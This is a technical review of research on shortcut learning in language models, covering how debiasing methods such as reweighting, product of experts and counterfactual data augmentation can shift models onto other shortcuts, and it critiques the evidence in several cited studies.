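Sun and Troitskii did not use probes or otherwise measure the model's representations, and they leave direct tests of where the shortcut sits to future work. Their results show a change in behaviour, and the claim about the tail is an inference from that change. Deleting the tail and keeping only a tenth of the pieces also discards much of what fine-tuning did, because it takes 73% to 78% of the pieces to account for 90% of the update's size, measured by squared singular values. Sun and Troitskii acknowledge that part of the improvement may come simply from moving the model back towards its state before fine-tuning.

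In one experiment, they put a marker in front of every negative film review in the training data, so that the marker predicted the label perfectly. On test reviews where the marker was uninformative, the fine-tuned model scored 51%, compared with 88% for the original model. The edit kept only 5% of the pieces and brought accuracy back to 87% by undoing the fine-tuning.

On the other datasets, keeping random pieces or only the weakest ones gave worse results than keeping the strongest, so the order of the pieces matters. A further control would multiply the whole update by a constant below 1, which also moves the model towards its original weights but treats all pieces alike. If that closed the gap as much at the same accuracy, the weakest pieces would have no special role.

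The method can remove only what fine-tuning added, so even deleting the entire update would leave any shortcut feature that the original model already encodes. A linear probe on pretrained BERT detects overlap 77.4% of the time, before the model has seen any inference data, and larger language models probably encode overlap too. Probing the original model, the fine-tuned model and several truncated versions would show whether the overlap feature weakens as the gap closes or the model only stops using it.

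## Tests for a switch to other shortcuts

A debiased model that no longer follows the targeted shortcut may have learned the task, or it may follow another shortcut in the same data. In *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, Ravichander and colleagues built datasets that can distinguish these outcomes and found that debiasing often made a model rely more on an untargeted shortcut. The evidence from natural data is less clear, because nobody has a complete list of the shortcuts to test for.

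### Two planted shortcuts

Each of the six datasets has two labels and two planted shortcuts. Three use pairs of ten-number sequences. The model has to decide whether the first sequence has a larger first number (Greater Number), whether its first five numbers have a larger sum (Sum), or whether either sequence's five-number sum is divisible by 7, 11 or 13 (Factorization). The other three use pairs of English sentences to test synonyms and antonyms (Lexical), statements with "and" and "or" (Logical), and pronouns that require common sense to interpret (Commonsense), as in "The sniper shot the terrorist because he had orders".

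The targeted shortcut is a single token. In the number tasks, for instance, the symbol 1 appears in some positive examples and the symbol 2 in some negative ones. The untargeted shortcut is an overlap between the two sequences. Their last numbers match in some positive examples, and their second-to-last numbers match in some negative ones. Other examples contain neither shortcut.

The measure of reliance is how often the model predicts the label that goes with a shortcut. For the token shortcut $w_1$, this rate is

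$$r = \sum_t \sum_{w_2} P(\hat y \mid w_1, w_2, t)\,P(w_2)\,P(t)$$

where $\hat y$ is the label that the token indicates, $w_2$ is the overlap shortcut and $t$ is the feature that determines the correct answer. All three are independent in the test data, so a model that ignores the token has a rate of 0.5. A model that always follows it has a rate of 1.

The rate also gives a difference in accuracy. Let $a$ be the accuracy on examples where the shortcut indicates the correct label, and $c$ the accuracy where it indicates the wrong one. If the two kinds are equally common, $r = (a + 1 - c)/2$, and therefore

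$$a - c = 2r - 1$$

### A switch in the lexical task

In the lexical task, "What the group hate most is the sickness" entails "What the group hate most is the illness" because the last words are synonyms. For the token shortcut, Ravichander and colleagues replaced "hate" with "like" in some entailments and with "love" in some of the other pairs. For the overlap shortcut, they put "What we think" or "What we believe" in front of each sentence, using the same phrase for both sentences in entailments and different phrases in the other pairs.

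They then debiased BERT against the token shortcut alone. The table shows the effect of example reweighting, averaged over five random seeds.

| | Standard fine-tuning | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of following the token | 0.902 | 0.486 |
| Rate of following the overlap | 0.750 | 0.999 |
| Accuracy without either shortcut | 67.6% | 67.1% |

By the formula above, the accuracy gap between pairs where the token helps and pairs where it misleads falls from 80 percentage points to about −3. The same gap for the opening phrases grows from 50 points to almost 100, so the debiased model gets nearly every pair wrong when those phrases mislead. It recognises synonyms no better than before.

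A researcher who knew only about the token could mistake this for a success. On a challenge set where "like" and "love" always indicate the wrong label, the standard model would score at most 20%. If the opening phrases in that set still matched the correct labels, the debiased model would score close to 100%.

The weights may explain why the model switches. The bias-only model gives each label a probability of 0.5 when the token is absent. If it is nearly certain of the label when the token is present, reweighting gives those pairs almost no weight in training. The opening phrases still predict the label in the remaining pairs, and they are much easier to learn than thousands of synonyms and antonyms.

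### When the switch happens

Reweighting and product of experts removed almost all reliance on the token in every task, lowering the rate from 0.85–0.99 to 0.47–0.50. The next table shows the rate for the untargeted overlap shortcut, with tasks ordered by the standard model's accuracy when neither shortcut is present.

| Task | Accuracy, standard | Overlap rate, standard | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularization |
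|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical | 100.0% | 0.637 | 0.904 | 0.746 | 0.627 |
| Greater Number | 94.5% | 0.534 | 0.590 | 0.603 | 0.587 |
| Sum | 83.0% | 0.606 | 0.904 | 0.627 | 0.563 |
| Lexical | 67.6% | 0.750 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.825 |
| Commonsense | 50.2% | 0.727 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.652 |
| Factorization | 49.9% | 0.687 | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.760 |

Reweighting and product of experts increase reliance on the second shortcut in all six tasks, though product of experts does so only slightly for Sum. Confidence regularization increases it in three tasks and decreases it in the other three, so Ravichander and colleagues' statement that debiasing "consistently increases" this reliance holds only for the first two methods. With confidence regularization, reliance on the second shortcut rises from 0.687 to 0.760 for Factorization, although they write that on the hardest problems this method picks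 up neither the second shortcut nor the task itself. Confidence regularization also reduces reliance on the token less than the other methods do, and the Commonsense model still follows the token at a rate of 0.683.

The switch is strongest on tasks BERT can't do well. With reweighting or product of experts, nearly every answer in Lexical, Commonsense and Factorization depends on the overlap. In Greater Number, which BERT mostly solves, reliance on the overlap rises only slightly.

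The Logical task shows that a model can switch to another shortcut even when it can solve the task without one. After reweighting, the model gets 99.7% of pairs right when neither shortcut is present. When the overlap is present, the model follows it at a rate of 0.904, so its accuracy on pairs where the overlap misleads can be at most 19%. A high score on examples without a shortcut therefore doesn't prove that the model ignores the shortcut elsewhere.

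Difficulty also depends on the amount of training data. Ravichander and colleagues measured difficulty by the length of an online code, the measure used in probing. Encoding 476 labels from each language task took 461 bits for Lexical, 477 for Logical and 480 for Commonsense, compared with 476 for guessing. Logical is about as hard as Commonsense by this measure, yet BERT solves it after training on 20,000 pairs. Commonsense has only 2,080 training pairs, so some of its difficulty may come from a lack of data.

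Further experiments on the lexical task varied the training data, with both shortcuts now right 90% of the time. With more data, models trained with reweighting or product of experts became better at ignoring shortcuts. As the share of wrong labels increased, models trained with standard fine-tuning or confidence regularization relied more on the token, and models trained with the other methods relied more on the overlap. Deleting every example with the targeted shortcut, instead of reducing its weight, led to the greatest reliance on the overlap. The effect of wrong labels matters because real datasets nearly always contain some.

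### Without a second shortcut

A model could be expected to learn the task if no other shortcut were available. Ravichander and colleagues tested this by planting only the token shortcut. Reweighting and product of experts again brought its rate close to 0.5, but accuracy on examples without the token rose clearly in only one task, Greater Number, from 86.7% with standard fine-tuning to 95.5% with reweighting and 95.2% with product of experts.

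Accuracy on the two hardest tasks stayed near chance. It was between 49.9% and 50.2% on Factorization with every method, and at most 52.8% on Commonsense. Debiasing lowered accuracy on some other tasks. Product of experts reduced it from 85.3% to 69.8% on Sum, and reweighting reduced it from 99.9% to 90.0% on Logical.

Once a debiased model stops using a shortcut, it can do at least three things: learn the task, follow another shortcut or guess. The rate for the targeted shortcut would be about 0.5 in all three cases.

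### How far the experiment reaches

Ravichander and colleagues acknowledge that their data are largely synthetic, have at most two shortcuts and contain no labeling errors except those they added. Real datasets usually have many shortcuts, which can depend on each other. The planted shortcuts also seem to have been perfectly reliable in the main experiments, whereas only about 89% of the fully overlapping pairs in MNLI are entailments. A model would be less likely to switch to a second shortcut if it were less reliable.

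They repeated the three language tasks with DeBERTa-large, a larger and more recent model than BERT, and reported the same conclusions. But the plot of these results refers to the token shortcut on its axis and the overlap shortcut in its caption, so it is unclear which one it shows.

Research on images has found a similar effect in more realistic data. In 2023, Li and colleagues reported that reducing reliance on one shortcut can increase reliance on another, which *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) calls the "Whac-a-Mole" effect. *MiMu* (2025), which proposes a way to reduce several shortcuts in transformers at once, cites the same finding. For large language models, *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) leaves measuring how shortcuts influence one another to future research.

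The shortcut a model turns to probably depends on how easy each one is to learn. In *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022), several shortcuts led to the correct answer. Models that extract an answer from a passage tended to use the answer's position, while multiple-choice models tended to use words that correlate with the label. Shortcuts that were easier to learn took fewer counterexamples to discourage. For harder ones, such as matching words between question and passage, adjusting the share of counterexamples wasn't enough. A training set with enough counterexamples to stop a model from using its preferred shortcut may therefore have too few to stop it from using the next one.

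### Narrow gains on natural data

On natural data, a researcher can at least check whether an improvement on one challenge set extends to others. Korakakis and colleagues checked this for nine earlier debiasing methods and for their own method, interpolated learning, which mixes the representations of examples with the same label. They used a challenge set for each dataset's best-known shortcut and stress tests that alter the input in several ways.

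They also used GLUE-X, a benchmark that takes a model trained on one dataset and tests it on others for a similar task. They ran only three of the earlier methods on it, none of which needs information about which training examples go against a shortcut.

| Test data | Standard fine-tuning | Earlier methods | Interpolated learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI: HANS | 62.4% | 69.7–72.5% | 75.6% |
| MNLI: stress tests | 62.9% | 61.9–63.1% | 66.5% |
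| FEVER: challenge set | 55.9% | 61.4–64.1% | 68.7% |
| FEVER: stress tests | 62.8% | 63.2–64.8% | 69.8% |
| Paraphrased questions: challenge set | 33.8% | 51.3–53.8% | 56.9% |
| Paraphrased questions: stress tests | 63.5% | 64.1–66.2% | 70.5% |
| GLUE-X: average | 69.3 | 69.4–69.9 | 72.4 |

The earlier methods gain 7 to 10 points on HANS, but their scores on the MNLI stress tests change by between −1.0 and +0.2. Their average gain on GLUE-X is at most 0.6. If debiasing had made these models much better at inference in general, their stress-test scores should have improved somewhat too.

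However, this doesn't show a switch to another shortcut. A model that had switched should do worse where the new shortcut misleads, but the stress-test averages hardly moved. The largest drop, for product of experts, is one point with a standard deviation of 0.8 over five runs, which is not significant at the 5% level. The same model also lost 1.1 points on ordinary MNLI data. The gains may be narrow, with the model using overlap less and everything else about as much as before.

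An average over the MNLI stress tests could still hide a switch to another shortcut, because a loss on one test could cancel a gain on another. For example, one test adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which should mislead a model that has come to rely on negation. Separate results for each test, from models debiased only against overlap, would be much more informative.

### The other end of the overlap scale

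Every pair in HANS has full overlap, so HANS tests only one end of the overlap shortcut. To examine the whole range, Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, trained BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI and tested them on SNLI pairs grouped by the share of hypothesis words that occur in the premise. The table shows accuracy with standard fine-tuning for five of their seven groups.

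| Share of words in the premise | BERT, entailed | BERT, not entailed | RoBERTa, entailed | RoBERTa, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 99.7% | 13.3% | 99.7% | 17.6% |
| 80% to under 100% | 92.9% | 83.0% | 95.9% | 92.7% |
| 40% to under 60% | 74.2% | 91.9% | 85.8% | 90.2% |
| Above 0% and under 20% | 55.5% | 96.7% | 68.6% | 96.0% |
| None | 61.6% | 95.2% | 77.2% | 93.6% |

The models' familiar preference for "entailment" is strong only when every word overlaps. When few words overlap, they prefer "not entailed", which Rajaee and colleagues call the reverse bias. This bias affects a wider range of sentence pairs.

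They then tested three debiasing methods. One trains for 20 epochs instead of three. Another continues training on "forgettable" examples, which a simple bag-of-words model never learned or learned and then forgot. The third uses product of experts with a TinyBERT. All three improved BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed half of HANS, and product of experts raised it from 29.3% to 62.2%. But on SNLI pairs with little overlap, the debiased models performed much like the standard ones.

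The reverse bias, treating a lack of overlap as a sign that the hypothesis doesn't follow, was there before debiasing, so it isn't a switch to another shortcut either. But it means that a model with a good HANS score may still rely on overlap.

Low accuracy on these entailments may also reflect a failure to match synonyms, which is less damning than a rule about overlap. In one example from Rajaee and colleagues, the premise has "several young people" at a table "playing poker", and the hypothesis has "youthful human beings" gathered around "a flat surface". If a model hasn't learned that these expressions match, it has little evidence of entailment, and "not entailed" is the better guess because most training pairs have that label. A researcher could distinguish the two explanations by replacing words in the hypothesis with synonyms the model has demonstrably learned and checking whether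 its answer changes.

### New shortcuts from edited data

Another debiasing method changes the training data. To make counterfactually augmented data, crowd workers edit an example slightly so that its label changes. If a premise describes two children eating a pizza, changing the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" to end in "drinking something" turns an entailment into a contradiction. Most words stay the same when the label changes, so those words should no longer predict it.

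*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) uses a linear model to explain why training on such data can go wrong. The label $y$ is 1 or −1, and each group of features equals $y\mu$ plus random noise, where $\mu$ is that group's mean for the positive label. The robust features $x_r$ keep the same relation to the label in every dataset, but the spurious features $x_s$ don't. An ideal edit changes $x_r$ to match the opposite label and leaves $x_s$ unchanged. When the original and edited data are combined, $x_s$ agrees with the label half the time, so the best linear model gives it zero weight.

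But workers may edit only some of the robust features. The unedited features then also match the label half the time, and the model stops using them for the same reason. In the pizza example, a model could learn to use only the verb, and miss the contradiction when "two children" becomes "three children".

The loss can outweigh the benefit. Suppose the noise has variance 1, the vectors $\mu_r$ and $\mu_s$ have length 1, and $s$ is the share of $\|\mu_r\|^2$ that belongs to the edited features. On test data where the spurious features are unrelated to the label, we can calculate the expected squared difference from a model that uses every robust feature and no spurious one:

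$$\text{without edited data: } \frac{1}{6}, \qquad \text{with edited data: } \frac{1-s}{2(1+s)}$$

Edited data therefore help only if $s$ is greater than one half. Joshi and He put the threshold at about 0.77, but their stated assumptions lead to one half. With either threshold, editing too few of the useful features is worse than editing none.

Their experiments with RoBERTa show the same problem. They trained it on either 1,400 ordinary SNLI examples or 700 originals plus 700 edits of one type. Training on edits that insert words raised accuracy on new insertions from 74.9% to 79.3%. But it lowered accuracy on edits that replace single words from 75.2% to 67.8%, and on edits that involve negation from 69.3% to 55.0%. With the amount of data fixed, adding more types of edit improved accuracy on MNLI.

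The edited data also strengthened the known shortcuts. Hypotheses with a negation word were even more likely to be contradictions than in the original sample, and pairs with more than 90% overlap were even more likely to be entailments. Models trained on these data did worse on examples where a negation word misleads. Accuracy fell from 57.5% to 49.6% on the negation stress test and from 63.3% to 55.7% on similar pairs from MNLI. Both drops are large compared with the variation between runs.

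This is the clearest case on natural language data of a debiasing method increasing reliance on a known shortcut. The workers' edits made the shortcut more predictive, so standard fine-tuning was enough to make the model use it more. The switch in the controlled tasks had a different cause, since only the training loss changed and the second shortcut stayed equally predictive. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) also found that models trained on edited data generalize no better than models trained on a similar amount of ordinary data, and can be less robust to challenge examples.

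Edits that preserve the label have a related limit. According to *Peel, Don't Whack*, a model whose predictions stay the same under a complete set of such edits depends only on the features that matter, but any real set covers only some of the shortcuts.

### Evidence of wider improvement

Other results suggest that debiasing can help beyond the targeted shortcut. The strongest evidence comes from Rajaee and colleagues, who also tested their models on WANLI, a set of inference pairs that GPT-3 generated and crowd workers checked. WANLI has fewer known artifacts than MNLI. Product of experts raised BERT's accuracy on it from 56.9% to 71.6% and RoBERTa's from 59.7% to 73.4%. A model that had only swapped one MNLI shortcut for another would probably not improve this much.

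Part of that gain could come from predicting "entailment" less often. On HANS, product of experts lowered the share of pairs that BERT labeled as entailment from about 85% to 55%. If the standard model also overuses that label on WANLI, using it less often would raise accuracy there even without better reasoning. The other two methods improved accuracy on WANLI by 2.3 points at most, so debiasing does not generally have this effect. Separate WANLI scores for each label would help show whether part of the gain comes from predicting "entailment" less often.

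The forgettable-examples method raised BERT's average HANS score from 63.9% to 73.8%. Its extra training includes many pairs that break the overlap rule, but the improvement hardly changed when Rajaee and colleagues removed all the non-entailed pairs with full overlap. Removing all those with at least 80% overlap also made little difference. The model must therefore have learned something from the remaining examples that also helps on HANS. It could be a better grasp of inference, but it could also be another surface feature or a weaker preference for "entailment".

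Korakakis and colleagues also found some wider gains. The earlier methods improved scores by up to 2.0 points on the FEVER stress tests and up to 2.7 on the paraphrased-question stress tests. Interpolated learning gained 7.0 points on each of these, 3.6 on the MNLI stress tests and 3.1 on GLUE-X. These results count against the idea that debiasing always just moves a model to the next shortcut. However, they come from the same paper as the duplicated probing results, and nobody seems to have replicated the gains.

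Both the wider gains and the switches to other shortcuts can be real. In the controlled tasks, the outcome depended on the training method, how well the model could do the task and which other shortcuts were available. These conditions also vary between natural datasets.

### Keeping several shortcuts

Honda, Oka and colleagues (2024), in *Not Eliminate but Aggregate*, argue against trying to eliminate shortcuts, because removing a shortcut lowers accuracy on ordinary data, where it still predicts the label. They also object that researchers usually tune debiasing methods on data with the same shift as the challenge set, which requires knowing in advance which shortcut will fail. This tuning also makes a switch to another shortcut harder to notice, because selecting the model with the best HANS score doesn't discourage reliance on shortcuts that HANS doesn't test.

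Their alternative replaces BERT's final classifier with $K$ classifiers, called experts, and a router that decides how much weight each expert gets for an input:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k(x)\, p^k(y \mid x)$$

Here $p^k$ is the prediction of expert $k$ and $\pi_k(x)$ is its weight. A training penalty encourages the router to send different inputs to different experts, which is meant to make each expert learn different features. At test time, the method can combine the experts pessimistically, to limit the damage if some of those features no longer predict the label. Honda and colleagues report significantly better robustness to such shifts, without tuning on challenge data.

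This approach is meant to keep the final answer from depending too heavily on any one shortcut, not to remove shortcuts from the model. It needs experts that rely on different features, and a shortcut they all use would remain a problem.

### Shortcuts missing from the list

Tests for a switch usually cover shortcuts already described, such as overlap, negation and sentence length. *UNMASK* extends that list with automatically generated patterns, but these cover only features that a short program can detect in the text.

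In *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025), Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues studied a less obvious shortcut, a link between a prompt's grammatical form and its subject area. The form is a sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. If questions about countries often have that form in training, a model may learn to answer with a country whenever a prompt has it. In their example, a model answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" but also to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same form but no meaning. A check for suspicious words could easily miss such a link, because it need not appear in the individual words of a prompt.

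To test this, they fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on facts from Wikipedia, giving each type of fact its own grammatical form. The 13-billion-parameter model completed 94% of the facts correctly in the form it had seen in training, but only 40% in a form from another subject area. When they kept the form but replaced key words with their opposites, the model still gave the original answer 93% of the time. With random words instead, it did so only 13% of the time, so it didn't rely on grammatical form alone. Model size made no consistent difference. With the original key words, switching to a form from another subject area lowered accuracy by 51 points for the smallest model, 41 for the middle one and 54 for the largest.

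Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in existing models, using prompts for sentiment classification and natural language inference. When they replaced words in the instructions with synonyms, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy on the inference task was 61% for forms they classed as familiar and 46% for the others. For GPT-4o, the figures were 44% and 21%. They call the results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative because they can't confirm that these models were trained on the relevant data.

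How the researchers chose the familiar forms is also a problem. They counted a form as familiar for an example if the model had answered correctly with the original wording, and as unfamiliar if it had not. A model that fails with one wording will often fail with a close paraphrase too, so some of the difference would appear even if grammatical form had no special role. The fine-tuning experiment avoids this problem because the researchers decided in advance which form went with which facts.
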